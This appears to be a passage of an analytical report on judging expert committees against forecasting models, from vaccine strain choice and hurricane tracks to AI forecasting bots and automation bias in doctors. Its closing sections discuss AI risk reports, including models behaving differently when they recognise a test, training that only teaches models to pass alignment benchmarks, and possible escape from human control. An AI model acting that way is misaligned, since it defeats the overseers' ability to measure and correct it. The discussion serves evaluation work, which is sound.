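A paired comparison, in which experts and model choose for the same seasons, is more efficient, because seasons in which both succeed or both fail cancel out. If *d* is the share of seasons in which only one of them succeeds,

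*n* = 7.85 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *d* at 30%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.29/0.01, or about 230 seasons. Only the experts would be right in roughly 46 of those seasons, and only the model in 23. Collecting all 230 would still take 115 years, and both the experts and the model would have been replaced by then.

PREDAC and WHO can be compared on 19 H3N2 choices. If exactly one of them had been right in 30% of those seasons, only about six seasons would help to tell them apart. The same one would have to be right in all six to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a five-to-one split would fall well short. The near tie is therefore consistent with a substantial advantage for either. Counting every virus in the vaccine as a separate decision would give six to eight decisions a year, but experts often keep the H1N1 and B strains unchanged and a model would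 often agree, so many of the added decisions would not help the comparison.

The Hurricane Center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 are also worth less than their number, because a forecaster who misjudges the high-pressure system steering a storm will probably repeat the error in the next several forecasts. When each storm contributes *m* forecasts and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, *n* forecasts are worth about

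*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With 13 storms, *m* is about 18.5. If *r* is 0.5, the 240 forecasts are worth about 25, and if it is only 0.2, about 53. Storms in the same season also share the same models and large-scale weather, so the true number may be lower still. Even so, at 25 a year the Center could collect 230 in about nine years, and it could go faster by using the eastern Pacific as well.

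A central bank's situation is closer to WHO's. It may publish four forecasts a year, but the periods covered by one-year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters overlap by about three-quarters. An energy shock will make several of them wrong at once, so the bank may learn little more from a year's four forecasts than from one.

### Getting more from each decision

Calling a vaccine strain a hit or a miss throws information away. A strain whose antibodies recognise 49% of viruses and one whose antibodies recognise 5% might both count as misses, though one is far better. With a graded measure, the number of paired decisions needed is

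*n* = 7.85 × (*s*/*g*)²

where *g* is the average gap between the two sides and *s* is how much that gap typically varies from season to season (its standard deviation). Suppose that antibodies to the experts' strains recognise 8 percentage points more of the circulating viruses on average than antibodies to the model's, and that *s* is 20 points. Then *n* is 7.85 × 6.25, or 49 meetings. That is about 25 years, which is still a long time but much less than a century. Testing more viruses in each season would make each score more precise without adding any seasons.

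Experts could also make more predictions at each meeting. They might estimate the share of each main clade in several regions three, six and twelve months later. These forecasts would be correlated, like those for a single storm, but the experts could check the three-month ones before the next meeting and find any errors while they still remembered their reasoning.

Recording forecasts in advance makes each case more trustworthy, though it doesn't add cases. The Bank records outside forecasters' predictions alongside its own report, so nobody can improve them later. The statistical forecasts compared with the Bank's are backtests, and the version of COMPASS used dates from after the energy shock that it handles better. COMPASS's small advantage two and three years ahead would be more convincing if staff had saved its forecasts at the time. Modellers who submit strain choices before a WHO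 meeting should also specify in advance the measure by which they want to be judged.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the result

A single miss is weak evidence about a committee's skill. Suppose a committee is equally likely to be good, meaning right 65% of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 55% of the time. After one miss, the probability that it is good falls from 50% to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or about 44%. Replacing the members after one bad winter would therefore be hard to justify on the result alone.

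The reasoning behind a miss can be more revealing. The Bank of England warns readers not to conclude from its errors that policymakers set interest rates wrongly "given the information that was available to them at the time". That is fair, since the committee could not have been expected to know in August 2021 what gas would cost a year later. But any committee can use the same argument to excuse any failure, so someone has to check what information was available and whether the members used it well. Predictable revisions, and a bias in unemployment forecasts that persists after a published warning, are failures to use available information well, and the invasion of Ukraine does not excuse them.

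Hindsight makes the check difficult, because a reviewer who knows that the Texas strain failed will find the warning signs in the file more striking than they were. WHO could give outside virologists the evidence from an old meeting, with names and dates removed, and ask them to choose a strain. If most chose the committee's strain, the miss was probably bad luck. If most chose a different one, the committee has something to learn. Reviewers should also examine some successes, since a committee can reason badly and be lucky.

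Some parts of the process produce far more data than the final choices do. Pereyaslov, Zemtsova and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the representativeness of influenza viruses*, checked whether European laboratories had sent their viruses to the London centre by 31 January, in time for the February meeting. Laboratories share many viruses each season, so a measure like this can show an improvement within a year or two. But faster sharing is worth pursuing only if it leads to better vaccines, and in Huddleston and Bedford's simulations it hardly improved forecasts for the following winter. A committee could therefore meet a target for prompt deliveries every year and still choose the wrong strain as often as before.

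## Do experts keep checking a model that is usually right?

As a model improves, its users get less practice at catching its errors, and a larger share of their overrides are mistaken, even if their judgement is as good as before. In experiments, experts often accept wrong advice from a computer, a tendency known as automation bias, but they also reject a good deal of correct advice. The evidence that relying on a model erodes their skill is mixed.

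### Why most overrides of a good model are mistaken

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and an expert who reviews its output flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers. In 100 cases, the expert flags 3 of the 5 errors and 9.5 of the 95 correct answers. Only 3 of the 12.5 flags, or 24%, are right. In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *h* the share of errors the expert flags and *f* the share of correct answers the expert flags,

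share of flags that are right = *eh* / [*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

The table applies this to the same expert with five different models. The last column assumes the expert overrides the model at every flag, which corrects an error if the flag is right and introduces one if it is wrong.

| Model's error rate | Flags that are right | Error rate after overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 19% |
| 20% | 60% | 16% |
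| 10% | 40% | 13% |
| 5% | 24% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 6% | 10.3% |

This expert improves the results of any model that is wrong more than one time in seven and worsens the results of more accurate models. The expert would have to flag no more than about 3% of correct answers to avoid worsening the results of the model with a 5% error rate.

Flags that are right only 24% of the time can still be worth acting on if a correct override prevents more than about three times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. Overrides that prevent a missed hurricane might meet that condition. The expert can also use a flag as a reason to check the case again. If a second look at the 12.5 flagged cases always gave the right answer, the errors would fall from 5 to 2.

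The calculation assumes the expert's skill stays constant, which is optimistic. Someone who reviews 200 cases a year sees 40 errors from a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but only 10 from one that is wrong 5% of the time. With so few errors, an expert who catches 60% on average could easily catch four of the 10 one year and eight the next. A supervisor might take years to notice that the expert's average had fallen to 40%.

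### Snellman's warning

In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, who led the scientific services division of the US National Weather Service's Western Region, complained that many weather forecasters came to work, accepted the computer's guidance, put it into words and went home. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. Forecasters had little reason to resist this habit, since they usually faced criticism if they departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom got praise if they were right.

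Some managers wanted forecasters to handle only the first few hours of each forecast and leave the rest to Model Output Statistics (MOS), formulas that turn a weather model's output into local forecasts such as the chance of rain. Snellman doubted that forecasters who accepted the MOS forecasts every day would perform well in a crisis. He compared them to athletes who had to play under pressure "without ever practicing".

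His evidence of decline was thin. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly less accurate over six years and then improved for two, and he conceded he needed more information to be confident of the cause. He had better data on his remedy. From December 1975, the Western Region scored each office's rain forecasts against MOS, ranked the offices and sent them the results every week. That winter, forecasters issued the region's best rain probabilities so far and, beyond the first forecast period, improved on MOS by more than ever before. But this was one winter with no comparison group, so the competition may not have caused the gain.

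In Snellman's figures for airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet between March and September 1976, compared with 11% for MOS, but the two scored about the same on the service's standard measure. Forecasters who predict low cloud more often will catch more of it, so these percentages would be more convincing with a count of false alarms.

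The National Hurricane Center's recent record only partly supports his warning. Its forecasters clearly haven't just passed on the best model's tracks, though they would have done better to follow those tracks more closely. They also still beat the models at predicting rapid strengthening.

### When people and AI decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided the differences in performance by the typical spread of scores.

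People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 units on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 units. The combination beat both by 0.46 units when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 units when the AI was better. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

One of these studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design and an equally accurate AI for three tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, experts become worse at judging when to override a model just as it becomes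 more accurate than they are.

Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average. People can also trust an AI too little. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, because they gave its advice too little weight.

### Doctors advised by language models

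Most of those experiments predate advice from large language models. The newer trials test doctors on written cases and do not include standing committees, but the doctors are experienced and the judgements are difficult.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases in the summer of 2025, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

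The training evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, and the doctors given bad advice on three cases also got no good advice on those cases. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from the bad. An AI that is wrong half the time is also a poor stand-in for one that is usually right, since people may check more carefully after noticing a few errors.

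Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a more reliable adviser, an AI system called CORA that gives citations with its answers. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

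The published counts include 219 cases in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them and the physician in 48. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 and kept their own in 31 of the 48, so they ended up right in 141 cases. Always following CORA would have made them right in 171. They kept their own answer 92 times and were right in 31 of those cases, or about a third. That is low, but higher than the 22% they would have achieved by always keeping their own answer, so they had some ability to tell when CORA was wrong.

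Citations made that harder. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Still, a wrong answer seems to be more dangerous when it comes with a plausible source.

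Doctors may defer less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors didn't adopt the chatbot's text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they caught its errors.

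### Does skill fade?

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, but only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the system's introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Even so, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

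If routine use of AI caused that fall, it weakened experienced doctors' skills within months. But the researchers compared two periods, not randomly chosen groups. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, which nearly doubled the number of examinations in the study. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) argues in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the patients probably remain. Busier doctors may also have spent less time inspecting the bowel, and Zhou points out that the study did not report inspection times.

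The doubt is greater because doctors in the study who were using the AI also found adenomas less often than doctors had before it arrived, in 25.3% of examinations. Doctors may have lost skill, with the AI making up only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

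| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept no significant gain without it. This is reassuring, but the experienced doctors' results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also counted different growths, and the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether.

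A weather office could run a similar test by hiding GDMI from its forecasters on a few past storms each year and checking whether their unaided track forecasts get worse. Giving every forecaster the same storms, none of which they had worked on, would avoid the problem of comparing different patients.

### What helps experts catch errors

Researchers have tested two remedies in randomised trials: warnings from other models and changes to the order in which people see the advice. The evidence for warnings is more encouraging.

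Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Some doctors also received a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the signal. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones, because models trained on similar text are likely to share some natural mistakes.

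Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice has had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested 70 US doctors and found no significant overall difference between answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the analysis first, compared with 75% without AI. Those who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the analysis, however, so the trial mainly shows how well doctors used good advice. Chanda's physicians all answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers.

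Everett and colleagues also found an unexpected problem when doctors answered first and then pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. Anyone who has experts answer before consulting a language model should therefore keep their answers out of the model's input until it has produced its own. Weather models don't have this problem, because the forecaster's draft isn't part of their input.

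Making a forecast before seeing the model's may be more useful for keeping experts in practice and measuring their unaided skill than for improving the day's forecast. A weather office could require it on one randomly chosen shift in five to limit the extra work. These trials did not test whether that would preserve skill over several years.

Any remedy that makes overriding the model more work could backfire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. This is another reason to have experts fill in the same form whether or not they override the model.

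Training on a model's past failures is still a proposal for the three kinds of committee. It would let experts practice catching errors, which they rarely get to do when a model is usually right, and it would be more specific than the general AI training that the doctors in Pakistan received. But the training would also need to include many cases where the model was right, or experts might start flagging more correct answers. Suppose training raises the share of errors that experts catch from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of correct answers they flag from 10% to 20%. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, only 17% of their flags would be right, down from 24%.

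Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of the work it is clearly better at. Only three of their 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance, and the average gain in those three could have been due to chance. The Hurricane Center might, for instance, take its track forecasts from GDMI and have its forecasters concentrate on wind. That would probably improve the forecasts at first, but the forecasters would lose their daily practice with tracks, which is why Snellman opposed a similar division in the 1970s.

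### Keeping a different kind of model

A second model can help an expert decide which doubts to act on. Suppose that, like the expert, it disagrees with 60% of the first model's errors and 10% of its correct answers, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. In 100 cases, both will disagree with 1.8 errors and 0.95 correct answers. When both disagree with the first model, they are right 65% of the time, compared with 24% for the expert alone. But together they catch only 36% of the errors. If the second model has most of the same faults as the first and disagrees with only 15% of its errors, the expert and the second model are right just 32% of the time when both disagree with the first.

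Physics-based weather models are good candidates for checking AI forecasts. Wallace Hogsett told the National Weather Service that the two kinds of model make different types of errors, which helps forecasters understand the full range of uncertainty. But physics-based models need enormous supercomputers, and AI models produce forecasts much more quickly. If AI track forecasts keep improving, a weather service may be tempted to save money by cutting back its physics-based models.

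A model whose errors are too large for it to be given any weight in a combined forecast can still be worth running if it tends to disagree with the best model when that model is about to fail. Average scores don't measure this warning signal, and forecasters would lose it if they stopped running the other models. They would also have less to fall back on in conditions unlike the AI's training data, and they could lose tools such as HAFS-A, which did better than the official long-range wind forecasts in the eastern Pacific in 2025.

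AI models also depend on physics-based ones. Weather services normally combine observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model to produce both the AI models' training data and the starting conditions for each run. A service that stopped making long physics-based forecasts would therefore still have to maintain the model. It would save some computing time but lose the independent forecast for the days when an evacuation decision is most difficult.

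But independence alone doesn't make a model a good check. The physics-based models may have kept the official track for Isaias too far west. Before making cuts, a weather service could count how often, over several past seasons, the physics-based models disagreed strongly with the best AI model, and how often the AI forecast was then badly wrong. It could repeat the count using only two physics-based runs a day instead of four, to see whether they would have given most of the same warnings.

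## Which lessons hold for general-purpose AI advisers?

A hurricane model such as GDMI only forecasts hurricanes, while a general-purpose AI adviser such as Claude or ChatGPT will answer almost any question a committee asks and give reasons for its recommendation. The practices that weather services and central banks use with their models mostly work for a general-purpose adviser when it forecasts something that people can soon check, but they work badly when it gives an opinion that no later event will confirm or refute.

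### Level with professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, automated forecasters that developers build on language models. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked its team of ten bots by their results on the other questions, so no bot could make the team through luck on the shared ones.

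On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities, and the score comparing the teams was

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of it)

If the professionals gave an 80% chance to an event that then happened, and the bots gave it 78%, the bots scored −2.5. The table, drawn from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), shows the bot team's average score in every season with such a contest.

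| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie, but one team could still be several points better, because the p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

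Results from a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) abandons his earlier view that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he was publicly sceptical only a year earlier.

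### A trial before use

A committee can test a model before relying on it by collecting its forecasts for a while without acting on them. This requires questions whose outcomes are known early and a model that doesn't change during the test.

An AI adviser's forecasts can be tested quickly on some subjects. ForecastBench can rank a new system provisionally about ten days after its developer submits it, once at least 225 questions drawn from regularly published data have resolved. A central bank that wants inflation forecasts two years ahead would have to wait two years to check them, and the developer would probably have replaced the adviser by then. For example, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed a February risk assessment by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) dealt mainly with Mythos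 5 and a system listed only as "Model 2".

A committee can't assume that a newer version of a model forecasts better. In the spring tournament, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other bots that Metaculus ran, and the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 with the same prompt and news service, though that gap could be chance. The software around the model, often called a scaffold, also matters, because it breaks a question into research steps, searches for news and combines several answers. Outside developers' bots took the top ten places that season, ahead of every bot that used Metaculus's standard prompt.

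A committee should therefore treat an AI adviser as new whenever its model, prompt or search tool changes, and run the old and new versions on the same questions until it can compare them. Short contests help, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes one every two weeks. But the committee can run both versions only if the developer keeps the old one available.

Testing an AI adviser on past questions (a backtest) would avoid the wait for outcomes, but a language model may have memorized those outcomes from its training data. Suppose an adviser gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right when it hasn't memorized the outcome, and has memorized the outcome of one past question in five. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70, or 76%, in the backtest. It will therefore appear better than an expert who is right 73% of the time, even though the expert is more accurate on questions whose outcomes the adviser hasn't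 memorized.

Telling the model to ignore what happened later does not erase what it knows. Search tools can also reveal later events, for instance through an old news page that an editor has since updated. The choice of questions can hint at the outcome too, because people tend to write questions about past events that turned out to matter.

Evaluators can check for memorization by comparing the adviser's accuracy on events before and after its training data end. A sharp drop suggests that it was recalling outcomes from its training data, although the later questions may just be harder. An evaluator could test this by giving both sets of questions to an older model whose training ended before any of the events. If the older model does equally well on both sets, memory is the likelier explanation for the newer model's drop. Evaluators can't just leave out the training cases, as they can with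 GDMI's storms, because few developers of general-purpose systems publish a list of their training data. Metaculus and ForecastBench avoid most of the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

### The same questions and an independent baseline

Like-for-like scoring requires the adviser and the experts to answer the same questions at the same time with comparable information. The Metaculus tournament nearly meets these conditions, but one bot, futuresearch, answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Its average score would have placed it in the top five, while its total score, which Metaculus uses to rank bots, put it 41st. A high average can similarly mislead a committee that lets its adviser skip questions.

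ForecastBench is weaker on this point, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and argues that a new round of human forecasts will only postpone the problem. Its objection to an old human baseline is still sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and cites the professionals' large leads at Metaculus, which the 2026 results have superseded.

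A baseline matters even more for an adviser that can read what everyone else thinks. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares these forecasters with someone who merely copies that price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably did better. The two that came close were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median.

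Dominus allowed for the false positives that 527 tests would produce. Given the result, a tie between a person and a machine on these questions may mean that neither added much to the price they both saw.

For a central bank, the equivalent of the price is the staff forecast or the path that financial markets expect. An AI adviser that has read the staff forecast can match its accuracy by repeating it. This is easier to test with a language model than with a human expert, who can't forget a number after seeing it. The bank can give the staff forecast to one copy of the adviser and withhold it from another, ask both the same question, and score their answers against the outcome. If only the copy that saw the forecast does well, the adviser is just repeating the bank's own work. Finding a baseline is harder for questions that no market or standard forecast covers.

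### Entering the combined forecast by stages

A weather service can give a new model a modest weight in a consensus forecast and increase it as the model's record grows. A committee can add an AI adviser in the same way if it gives probabilities. The committee would decide beforehand what record justifies a higher weight, and reduce the weight again when the adviser's version changes.

The spring tournament gives some reason to expect a gain from combining human and AI forecasts. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the two teams may have made different mistakes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also recommends combining superforecasters with AI, though Good Judgment has an interest in keeping its own forecasters employed. Scoring the combined forecasts on those 99 questions would test the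 idea better than either argument.

Adding more advisers soon stops helping. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the top ten. Many bots are weak, and bots that rely on the same few language models probably share mistakes. A committee that consults the same model in three sessions gets much less than three independent opinions. One developer included the model Grok in an ensemble because its errors correlated weakly with those of the other models.

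None of this works for advice in prose, because a committee can't average "delay the product" with "release it" the way it can average probabilities of 40% and 70%. It would instead have to ask for the probability of particular consequences and then weigh those consequences itself.

### Logging the advice and the override

Each log entry needs a fixed piece of advice to compare with the committee's decision. GDMI produces one forecast per cycle, the same for everyone. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change of wording can make them differ more. Suppose 30% of its answers support the chair's preferred course. If the answers are independent, a chair who asks three times has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of getting at least one supportive answer. The log should therefore hold the model version, the full prompt, every answer and a rule for which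 answer counts, in addition to the four items in the minimum record of an override.

Software can save all of this automatically, so AI advisers meet this requirement more easily than human ones. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already does something similar for forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities and written reasons from three companies' AI systems. For six main events, readers can also see the experts' median forecasts.

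Unlike the forecasting algorithms in these cases, general-purpose AI advisers give written reasons. A hurricane forecaster who disagrees with GDMI sees only a line on a map and can judge it only by its past accuracy. An AI adviser's argument may be persuasive even when its conclusion is wrong, as CORA's citations seem to have been for Chanda's physicians. The argument also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

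A committee could test how the AI adviser's arguments affect its judgement. Members would see only the adviser's probability for a randomly chosen half of the questions, and both the probability and the argument for the rest. If reading the arguments leads members to accept more wrong advice but no more right advice, the committee should leave them out. It might still want to read them later, when it examines a forecast that turned out wrong.

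### Answers that nobody can check

All these practices depend on scores. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. A June progress report by METR (2026) found that AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to check.

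This gap depends on whether a question has a definite answer, not on whether it needs judgement. Prediction-market questions often need judgement about events with no close precedent, and an AI system has ranked above the superforecasters' median on them, but they still have definite answers. A good record on them shows that an adviser can estimate the chance of a coup, but is much weaker evidence that it can judge whether a constitution is good.

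Some factual questions never get a clear answer. In August 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions, and rated it "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security writer, notes that the previous rating was "very low". METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

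A calculation shows how much that doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is initially 80% sure that the risk is low, and that the tests give a reassuring result 95% of the time when it is. If they would also give one 80% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result raises the assessor's confidence only to 83%. If they would do so only 20% of the time, it raises that confidence to 95%. Nobody knows the real figure for dangerous models, because there is no set of past cases in which the risk was known to be high.

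A period without a disaster is evidence against frequent, obvious failures, but only weak evidence against rare catastrophes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, part of its confidence came from weeks of public use without a major incident. But suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 1% or 5%, and both seem equally likely at the start. A whole year without one raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 51%.

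The National Hurricane Center, by contrast, can score hundreds of forecasts a year, and a persistent fault in its methods shows up in the yearly tables. Anthropic had published only two of these risk reports by August. They give ratings in words, and no measurement short of serious harm would show that a "low" rating was wrong. Faults in the safeguards can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to the same security commentary, Anthropic revised its rating for a category of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers that it had missed.

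METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up its research. The additional access helped METR less than one might hope, because much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations. The public can't easily judge for itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration.

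Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A committee can largely avoid the problem with forecasts by scoring every forecast the adviser makes in its ordinary work, which leaves no separate test to recognise. Nobody can use this method to learn, for example, how a model would behave if it had the chance to escape human control, because everyone wants to prevent that situation.

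Anthropic has already used an AI adviser in this kind of assessment. Its report includes Claude's review of the misalignment analysis. A model may well find gaps in a long argument that the human writers missed, and people can check each one. But they have no comparable way to score the model's overall opinion of whether the conclusion is right.

Cotra complains that AI companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Assessors could break a large question into smaller ones whose answers will become known, such as whether outside testers will find a way around the monitoring within six months. They could also plant faults in a model and count how many the tests catch. Both methods would let assessors check the judgments of the experts and an AI adviser against results. Success on the smaller questions would still be incomplete evidence about the large one, since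 a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

### Handing over calls as scores warrant

Supporters of following the model can use the tournament results to argue for delegation. By Grove and Meehl's reasoning, an adviser should make the forecasts for a class of questions even if it only matches the experts on them. This would free the committee for other work.

The committee should define a tie before relying on one. It could decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up to save work, say 5 points on the Metaculus scale, and hand the forecasts over to the bots only if their whole margin of error lies above −5. In spring 2026 the bots' margin ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so they would have narrowly qualified. In the summer their average was better, but the margin reached down to about −6.5, so they would have failed.

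The committee should apply the test to each type of question separately. In the spring, the bots led by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers and trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. The comparison included only 21 numerical questions, so it would be too early to hand that type over to the bots, but the pattern suggests where more data would be useful. Authority should return to the experts when the adviser's score falls below the limit, and provisionally whenever its version changes. The experts would also need to keep making some of the forecasts themselves to keep their skills current.

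The opposing view is that people should keep authority wherever nobody can score the outcome. Without a record of past accuracy, a committee can judge an AI adviser only by how persuasive it is, and can't tell a good version from a bad one. The public can at least hold a human committee to account.

Human experts have no scores on these questions either, which weakens this view. Cotra's warning about relying on opaque judgement applies as much to a committee of distinguished people as to a model. Human authority here rests on accountability, which is reason enough for people to make the decision but does not ensure that they will make it well. Nor is accountability a reason to exclude AI, since an AI adviser can look for errors and missing evidence before people decide.

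The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most decisions contain both kinds of question. A central bank could let an adviser estimate this quarter's growth once the adviser's record justified that, while members decided how much unemployment to risk in order to bring down inflation. The main dispute is over questions whose answers come late or are ambiguous, such as inflation in three years or the best vaccine strain. A committee that wants to keep its power has a motive to call such questions impossible to score, and a company selling an adviser has a motive to propose a measure that favors its product. An outside evaluator should therefore decide which questions can be scored, and by what measure, before either side sees the scores.
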